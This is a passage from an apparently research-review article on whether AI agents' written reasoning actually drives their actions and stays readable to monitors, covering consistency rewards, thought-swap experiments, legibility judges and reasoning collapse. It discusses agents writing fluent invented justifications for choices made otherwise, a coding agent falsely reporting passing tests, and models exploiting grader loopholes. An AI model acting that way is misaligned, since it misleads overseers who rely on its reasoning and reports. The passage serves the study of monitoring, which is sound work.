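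A smaller model called Pinocchio estimates the probability c(u, v) that the two ends of a link are consistent. The driving model then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u, v)\right],$$

where ADE is the average distance between the planned path and an expert's, and each λ sets the weight of a link. Because of the logarithm, one badly inconsistent link costs more than several slightly doubtful ones.

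All the models in the table below started from the same model, fine-tuned on expert driving annotated with reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they wrote their own thoughts. The test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

| Training after fine-tuning | Path error (ADE) | All five links consistent | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
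| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for reasoning that helps predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward based on counterfactual swaps of reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reward for matching the expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent model, but its path error was about 4% higher than that of a model trained for accuracy alone. The consistency advantage may be inflated because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, both labelled the data Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. The driving model may partly have learned Gemini's idiosyncrasies. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95% of a sample of 100 thoughts, which limits how inflated the advantage could be.

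Training for accurate paths also raised consistency, from 27.7% to 43.4%, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Thoughts and paths will agree more often if each becomes more accurate, even if neither influences the other, so the increase does not show that the model began to rely on its thoughts.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency between a thought and an action doesn't prove that the action came from the thought. They argue that consistency is at least necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, but this holds only if each step follows sensibly from the one before. If a model turned left whenever it wrote "turn right", its actions would depend entirely on its thoughts but be inconsistent with them every time.

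They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, and had Gemini judge whether each model responded both in words and in its path. The model trained with Pinocchio did both in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three, which is very weak evidence that consistent reasoning makes driving safer in rare situations.

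### Why would trained agents resist conflicting thoughts?

The file-lock and grid-world agents followed inserted thoughts, while Liu and colleagues' agents increasingly took the action they would have taken without one. One possible explanation for the difference is that agents rely more on a thought when they have to work out the action than when the prompt already makes it obvious.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the history favours action A over action B by d, measured in log-odds, and that a thought recommending B pulls the other way by t. The probability that the agent chooses B is then

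$$p(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,d - t}}.$$

Suppose the thought's influence on the action, t, is 3. If the history's direct influence toward a different action, d, is 1, the agent follows the thought 88% of the time. If d is 5, it does so only 12% of the time. Fine-tuning raises d wherever the history is enough to predict the action, so an agent could become much less likely to follow a conflicting thought even if t stays the same. Where the action is hard to predict without reasoning, d stays low and the thought still determines the action.

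Some of the grid-world results fit this well. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's thought claiming that its second choice was correct. When the agent had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, this always changed its preference to the suggested action. When the probability was 0.95 or more, it did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. (One sentence can evidently be powerful. To overturn a probability of 0.95, it has to shift the odds between the two actions by a factor of at least 19.)

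*Fast ECoT* (2025) found a similar result for robots. It forced a robot model to act after each step of its reasoning and measured how much each movement differed from the one the model made after the full thought. With no reasoning at all, the movement was already close to the final one. The paper suggests this is because the model started from one that had learned to act without reasoning, which would give it a large d from the start.

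*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) also provides support, from question answering. It used the probabilities of a model's direct answers to measure the model's confidence before reasoning. The higher the confidence, the more often the reasoning supported the answer the model already rated most likely. Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's score on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised its score on a set of algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

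A strong direct preference for an action can also shape the thought. If an agent nearly always writes thoughts that favour the action it would have taken anyway, its thoughts will rarely change what it does, even though it would follow a different thought supplied by an experimenter. Swapping thoughts therefore measures how much influence a thought can have, which may be far more than it has in normal use.

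Other results don't fit the hypothesis in its simplest form. In the file-lock study, the agent that didn't reason could have avoided most of its violations without working out which locks were current. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files, 106 involved files that were explicitly described as locked in the history and whose lock hadn't changed since. The relevant fact was in the prompt, but the agent still needed a thought to act on it. In the first set of swaps, the lock was also stated plainly in the history, but the agent followed the inserted thought instead.

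The hypothesis therefore has to be about what the model can do with the prompt, rather than what the prompt contains. Qwen3-8B had no training on the file-lock task, so even a plainly stated lock may have had little influence on its direct action. After training on thousands of similar steps, the same fact might be enough to determine that action. This version is harder to refute because whenever a model follows its thought, one can say afterwards that its direct preference must have been weak. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the direct preference first, then use it to predict which steps a swapped thought will change.

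The studies differ in training as well as in tasks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on GPT-5.4's trajectories, while the researchers in the file-lock, poker and grid-world studies used existing models as they were. Training on an agent's own trajectories could have a different effect still. A direct test would be to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on its own successful file-lock episodes and repeat the swaps as training proceeds. If the hypothesis is right, dependence should fall first for files whose locks never change.

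### Faithfulness before and after training

Mendi and Bent come close to testing an agent that learns from its own thoughts, though each attempt is a single decision rather than a trajectory. They had Qwen3-8B reason about whether to speak, kept the thoughts that led to the right decision, and fine-tuned the model on those decisions. The thoughts stayed in the training text but were masked from the loss. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions were no better than before. Mendi and Bent attribute the lack of improvement to the outcome filter, which keeps only cases the model could already solve.

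Training on the decisions alone, by contrast, raised the score (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent) from 0.096 to 0.620 when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.367 when the model reasoned first. Mendi and Bent also trained probes to read the decision from the model's activations. In the model trained to answer directly, the probes could read the decision as soon as the model had read the prompt, whereas in the reasoning model they could read it only during the thought. This is what one would expect if the reasoning model hadn't yet decided when it began to write, although the decision a probe reads isn't necessarily the one that controls the action.

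A further experiment used reinforcement learning to directly reward decisions that depended on the model's thoughts. A correct decision earned 1 point, plus 0.3 if the model would have decided differently with its thought cut short. The resulting model scored 0.549, compared with 0.520 for one rewarded only for correct decisions, but this difference is within the normal variation between training runs.

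The bonus also has a loophole. Silence is usually the right choice, so a model that speaks whenever its thought is cut short would earn the bonus for nearly every correct silence, whatever its thoughts contained. It would be better to base the reward on a comparison between the complete thought and a different complete thought.

Reinforcement learning can also empty thoughts of content. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes "template collapse", in which an agent writes much the same reasoning whatever situation it is in. To detect this, the researchers estimate which of 64 prompts a thought most likely came from. If the thoughts have collapsed, the right prompt ranks first only about 1.6% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Such an agent may still act sensibly, but it must be getting information about its situation from the history, since the thought contains none. The paper links the collapse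 to tasks on which all of the agent's attempts earn similar rewards, which give little signal about which reasoning worked.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a language model to judge the reasoning of models that answer questions about images, and found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded search agents for basing their thoughts on the retrieved text and their answers on their thoughts. Compared with a similar agent without these rewards, the rewarded agent's thoughts were about 14% more faithful to the text, its answers were about 7.7% more faithful to its thoughts, and it answered more questions correctly. These are again measures of consistency, so they don't show whether the answers came to depend more on the thoughts.

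The result may also depend on when in training researchers measure it. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained models to compare and sort, and recorded how often they gave a correct answer after incorrect reasoning. This happened most often partway through training, when the models had found a shortcut to the answer but hadn't yet learned to follow the steps, and became less common later. If agents go through a similar phase, a single measurement could fall at the point when their actions are least faithful to their reasoning.

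## Can people read the reasoning of trained agents, and does training keep it readable?

People can usually follow the thoughts that agents write. In 120 runs by software-engineering agents, readers judged that at least 96% of actions fitted the preceding thought. Training can make thoughts easier or harder to read. Agents trained by imitation pick up the style of the thoughts they are trained on, so they tend to write readable thoughts when those examples are clear. Reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes does not reward agents for staying readable, and it has left some writing fluent thoughts that have little to do with their situation.

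### Measuring legibility

A thought is legible if a reader can follow it and predict the next action from it. The simplest way to measure this is to ask people. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had people rate reasoning on five-point scales. The questions included whether they could follow each step without confusion and whether they could anticipate the next one. Such ratings measure how clear the text feels, but not whether the reader's expectations were right.

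Model judges cost less than human readers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that has a language model score reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, so reasoning in a language other than the prompt's scores 0. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in the wrong language can therefore still score 4 for coverage, while a clear remark that leaves out the calculation scores high for legibility and low for coverage. Wrong or confused reasoning can also get full marks for legibility.

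Emmons and colleagues tested their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by deliberately damaging good reasoning. When they put it into code or replaced its words with nonsense, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted paragraphs, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. They then scored five reasoning models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

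These scores are reassuring about question answering, but they are weaker evidence about agents. Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers, because a model that finds a question too hard may write confused text for reasons unrelated to transparency. But a developer reading an agent's trajectory often wants to know why it failed, and the scores leave out failures. Emmons and colleagues also chose hard questions, because a model can solve an easy one without relying on its written reasoning, and the text may then be a rationalisation. Many steps in an agent's trajectory are easy enough for this to happen.

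The most direct test is to hide the action and ask a reader to predict it. The reader should also make a prediction from the history alone, because some actions are obvious without any thought. For history h, thought r and action a, the thought's contribution is

$$P(\text{reader predicts } a \mid h, r) - P(\text{reader predicts } a \mid h).$$

If readers predict 75% of actions with the thoughts and 70% without them, the thoughts add only 5 percentage points of accuracy, however clear they seem. The test has the same weakness as Zhu and colleagues' Recon, since a thought can get a perfect score just by naming the action.

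### Fluent and clumsy thoughts

None of these measures shows whether the agent used its thought. Suppose two agents have to book the cheapest direct train before noon, and both choose the 10:15.

The first agent always selects the train at the top of the page, but it writes, "I compared the morning trains. The 10:15 is direct and costs £31, less than any other direct service, so I will select it." When an experimenter reorders the list, the agent selects whichever train is now at the top and writes an equally smooth comparison to justify that choice.

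The second agent writes, "940 no, change york. 1015 direct 31. 1120 direct 44. so 1015". When the experimenter changes 44 to 24 in this text, the agent chooses the 11:20 instead.

Most readers would find the first thought clearer, and it predicts the action perfectly, but only the second thought influenced the choice of train. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues keep legibility separate from faithfulness, and describe their scores as a complement to tests on models that may try to mislead a monitor.

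Readers can also misjudge which parts of the text mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compares, sentence by sentence, how people interpret reasoning with how the model uses it, and finds that the two differ. A reader may take "Wait, that can't be right" for the turning point, but the sentence could have had no effect on the answer.

### What readers found in software-engineering agents

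*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) is the closest study of agents' own thoughts. It sampled 40 trajectories from each of three bug-fixing agents: RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. About a quarter of the runs had succeeded. The sample contained 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. The study didn't compare the agents' thoughts before and after training.

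Bouzenia and Pradel developed their labels as they read. They labelled about 14,000 pairs, such as a thought and the action that followed it, or two consecutive thoughts. They called an action misaligned if it didn't fit the thought before it. They called a thought redundant if it only repeated the previous one, and contradictory if it conflicted with it. They also labelled how each thought responded to the last result.

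| Share of pairs | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action misaligned with thought | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Thought redundant | 9.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Thought contradicts the previous one | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Thought changes direction | 6.3% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Thought misreads the last result | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Thought ignores the last result | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.2% |

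The remaining thoughts mostly followed on from the previous thought or added detail to it. AutoCodeRover's figures are based on much less text than the others' because it took about 6 steps per run, compared with 34 for RepairAgent and 29 for OpenHands. Its 3.7% represents only about nine misaligned actions.

Some of the worst thoughts were easy to read. On one bug, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, then wrote at the next step that the previous fixes had failed and the bug was still there. In failed runs, it often wrote that the last fix had failed and it needed a new one, without saying why the fix had failed or what to try instead. A legibility judge would not mark down any of these sentences. Bouzenia and Pradel connect RepairAgent's contradictions to the model behind it, GPT-3.5, which often makes trivial mistakes.

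A single misaligned action can waste many steps. On the same bug, RepairAgent found a plausible fix, decided to refine it, and then submitted an empty one. It had the correct patch by step 6 but kept going until step 38.

Misalignment was more common when agents failed. The rate was 1.0% in OpenHands' successful runs and 3.5% in its failed ones, and for AutoCodeRover it was 0% and 4.8%. Bouzenia and Pradel also report that 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained at least one misaligned action, compared with 1 of its 10 successful runs. But the failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps instead of 22. If every step had the same 1.4% chance of misalignment, we would expect at least one case in

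$$1 - 0.986^{40} \approx 43\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.986^{22} \approx 27\%$$

of runs of those lengths. With only ten successful runs, one is not surprisingly few. Length could therefore explain most of this particular contrast, and a hard bug could cause both the confusion and the failure. Bouzenia and Pradel say themselves that their analysis doesn't establish what causes what.

### Reading trajectories that are too long to read

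Readers can check each thought in a trajectory and still lose track of the whole run. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a vocabulary for summarising long trajectories. They used 565 descriptions of agent behaviour from research papers to define 10 broad kinds of activity, such as planning, retrieving information and evaluating, which they divided into 120 narrower categories. A language model then reads a trajectory step by step, labels phrases from the thoughts and actions, and divides the run into phases.

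They illustrate this with two bug-fixing runs by an agent called SWE-agent. In the successful run, the agent located the bug, patched it, verified the fix and submitted it, all in 10 steps. The failed run took 16 steps, including two dead ends before the agent found the right file. In its last thought, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test the changes, that it couldn't run the web server needed to do so, and that it would submit anyway. A reader who saw only the actions would know that the agent submitted an untested patch, but not that its text had raised the need for a test first.

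Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 runs. An agent acknowledged that it couldn't check something and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A broader measure gives somewhat better evidence. Reflection on earlier steps made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three steps of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points.

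The labels are reasonably consistent between readers. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences and had a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for the broad activities and 0.72 for the next level of detail. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A model and the main human labeller had kappas of 0.74 and 0.71. But the sentences came from research papers, where people had already described an agent's behaviour in tidy prose. Raw trajectories are messier, and Gao and colleagues say that fine-grained interpretation and diagnosis need further validation.

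This method also summarizes thoughts without checking them, so the summaries are shorter and easier to read but no more faithful than the thoughts themselves. For example, the label for the failed run records that the agent wrote it couldn't run the server. A developer can't tell from the label whether that was true, or whether it was the reason the agent stopped.

### Imitation copies a style

Supervised fine-tuning copies wording, so it directly affects how readable an agent's reasoning is. *TimeWarp* includes an example from the thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B, before and after training on GPT-5's full responses. The task was to determine which of two plane crashes killed more people.

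Before training, the model wrote a rambling commentary on the current page. It didn't find either article there but answered anyway, incorrectly choosing the crash in China because only that headline gave a number of deaths.

After training, the same model began with one sentence saying it would search the news site and confirm the number of casualties. It then wrote a seven-step plan, the number of the current step, a short memory note and a search command. A reader could easily have predicted the command.

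Ishmam and Marino report that training generally made this model's thoughts more structured, partly reflecting the format of responses from GPT-5, its teacher. The thought in their printed example is also much shorter after training, though they don't present this as a general result. The model learned GPT-5's format more reliably than its skill at the tasks, and scored slightly lower overall than before training.

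Ishmam and Marino also found that agents sometimes took a different action from the one their reasoning supported. In one case, an agent's reasoning supported the answer "One", but it sent the user "Two". This happened in both trained and untrained agents, but it was more common in untrained ones and in the final action of a task. So imitation may improve consistency as well as style.

A self-trained agent has no teacher's style to copy. If clear and muddled thoughts lead to success equally often, filtering by outcome keeps them in about the same proportions, so self-training should leave the style roughly unchanged. Over several rounds, though, rare phrasings may disappear by chance because the model samples only a limited number of attempts. Self-training doesn't guarantee clear thoughts, but it should be less likely than imitation of a teacher to change the style abruptly.

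### Are the clearest thoughts the best training data?

If clear thoughts were also the best training data, developers could choose for both at once. Bhambri and colleagues tested this with question answering rather than agents. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on reasoning about facts that overlap in time, such as who held one post while someone else held another. All the reasoning came from outside the student, in four forms:

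- the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, where it had reached the correct answer
- summaries of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words
- explanations of the answer, also by GPT-4o-mini, which had seen R1's reasoning
- short, correct reasoning that a program had generated from the relevant facts

Of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B were most accurate when trained on R1's original reasoning. The program's reasoning was among the worst training data for all four.

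People's preferences were the opposite. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 25 people for each form and showed each person five examples. (The total number of participants is 100 in the abstract, which matches 25 per form, but 125 in the introduction.) The table shows some of the ratings. Higher ratings are better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

| | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's reasoning |
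|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The gap between R1's reasoning and the program's is large and statistically significant. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve performance and should produce explanations for users separately.

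The best training text in the experiment was hard to read, but that may not be why it worked. R1's reasoning can also be very long, which gives a student model more tokens to learn from and more intermediate steps to copy. Deliberately incorrect reasoning did about as badly as the program's correct reasoning, so clarity probably isn't what made the program's reasoning poor training data. A fairer test would compare R1's reasoning with a clearer version of the same length that keeps every step.

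The experiment also didn't measure how readable the trained students' output was, because participants rated only the different kinds of training text. The proposal to write explanations separately has another drawback for agents. The explanation would be a post-hoc thought by design, so a developer who read only the explanation would see less of what led to the action.

### What happens when only the outcome counts

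Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward strengthens whatever text came before a success, readable or not. Language mixing was an early sign of this. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 also describes R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its thoughts mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Emmons and colleagues found that R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese, whatever language the user wrote in, but rarely enough that it scored 99.2% for legibility.

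When agents act over many steps, their thoughts can lose their content while staying fluent. *RAGEN* (2025) identified degraded reasoning as a problem specific to training such agents. *GTR* (2025) gives examples from agents that see their environment as images. In a household task, one agent repeatedly wrote that the image showed nothing relevant or offered no useful information. A person could easily read these sentences but would learn almost nothing from them about what the agent would do next.

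*RAGEN-2* offers an explanation of how such thoughts can escape notice. Developers often monitor the variety of an agent's text, measured as entropy, and take a fall in variety as a warning. If X is the agent's situation and Z its thought, the total variety of its thoughts splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The first part, the mutual information, is how much the thought reveals about the situation. The second is how much the thoughts vary when the situation stays the same.

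Suppose two agents start equally often in each of four rooms. The first always writes the same sentence in a given room, and that sentence names the room. The second picks at random from four stock sentences, such as "Let me think carefully about my next move", whichever room it is in. Each agent uses its four sentences equally often, so the entropy of the text, H(Z), is 2 bits for both. All 2 bits are information about the room for the first agent, and none are for the second. A developer who measures only the variety within each room would find 0 bits for the first agent and 2 for the second, and would worry about the first even though its sentences identify the room.

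In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, the agents wrote their own thoughts, and most were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. Without a countermeasure, their thoughts became less tied to the situation well before the success rate fell, though the thoughts within each situation stayed varied. Across training runs, measures of the link between thought and situation correlated with success at up to +0.39, while measures of variety correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is useful as a warning, but it leaves most of the differences in success unexplained.

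The proposed cause lies in how the updates work. Suppose that the agent attempts task x G times, earning rewards R₁ to R_G with average R̄. The part of the update that comes from the rewards is

$$g_{task}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i \mid x),$$

where π(τ_i | x) is the probability of the i-th trajectory. If every attempt earns the same reward, each R_i − R̄ is zero and this part vanishes. But training usually includes other terms, which keep the model close to its starting point and its text varied. These push on every thought regardless of the situation, so when the rewards carry no signal, they are all that is left.

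The remedy is to skip tasks on which the attempts earn similar rewards. For the main model, this raised the success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The thoughts also stayed more closely tied to the situation. Results varied across other models and algorithms, and a few scores fell slightly. The improvement fits the explanation, but skipping uninformative tasks should also give the agent cleaner feedback on its actions, so it could succeed more often for reasons unrelated to its thoughts.

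*RAGEN-2* also treats shorter thoughts as a symptom of collapse, because thoughts shrank in all eight training runs it plots. But thoughts shrank even in the one run that used the remedy. Agents may also write less because they no longer need to, as Cheng and colleagues' agents did when they learned to skip thoughts. A developer can't tell from length alone whether an agent has become efficient or its thoughts have become empty.

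### Rewarding the thoughts themselves

If outcome rewards let thoughts decay, one response is to reward good thoughts too. *RAGEN* recommends rewards that take the reasoning into account, and *GTR* guides the agent's thoughts during training to prevent their collapse. But a grader can judge only the text, so it can reward a thought that looks like the reason for an action even if the agent acted for a different reason.

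The agent that always selects the first train shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the cheapest direct train is usually at the top of the page, so the agent usually succeeds. It writes "The first one looks fine" 80% of the time and an invented comparison of prices 20% of the time, and selects the first train either way. A developer now adds a judge to the outcome filter. The judge passes 10% of the lazy thoughts and 90% of the careful-looking ones. Among the trajectories that pass, the share with a comparison is

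$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%.$$

If the agent learns to reproduce this mix, the next round of filtering raises the share to about 95%. The thoughts look far better after two rounds, but the agent still selects the first train every time. The developer also now rarely sees "The first one looks fine", which was a fair warning about how the agent chose.

The same selection would do less harm to an agent that relied on its thoughts. If writing a comparison led the agent to compare the trains, the judge's preference would also improve its choices. So rewarding thoughts is safest when actions already depend on them, but that dependence is hard to establish. Foutter and colleagues and *Beyond Correctness* used consistency rewards, but their results don't show whether the thoughts gained any influence on actions.

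A judge's rules can also create loopholes. Emmons and colleagues give full marks for coverage when a model says that it guessed on a multiple-choice question, because an admitted guess is transparent. They point out that a model could exploit this by reasoning badly and then claiming to have guessed. Their prompt is meant for evaluation, and training a model against it would reward such exploits. DeepSeek's language reward is safer in this respect because it counts words and doesn't judge the quality of the reasoning. It can make a thought easier to read, but a high score is unlikely to be mistaken for proof that the thought is honest.

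One alternative is to hide the thoughts from whatever assigns the reward. OpenAI describes doing this with its automated graders in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The agent then gains nothing directly by writing thoughts that please the grader, but training can still affect the thoughts in other ways. The outcome reward reinforces the thoughts that precede a success, and because the same weights produce thoughts and visible answers, training the answers to sound a certain way may change the thoughts too. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its flagship model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

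Developers can still measure legibility without rewarding it, by scoring a sample of thoughts after training and keeping the scores out of both the reward and the filter. Using the scores to choose between finished models would again select for thoughts that look good, but choosing among a few models exerts far less pressure than rewarding every thought.
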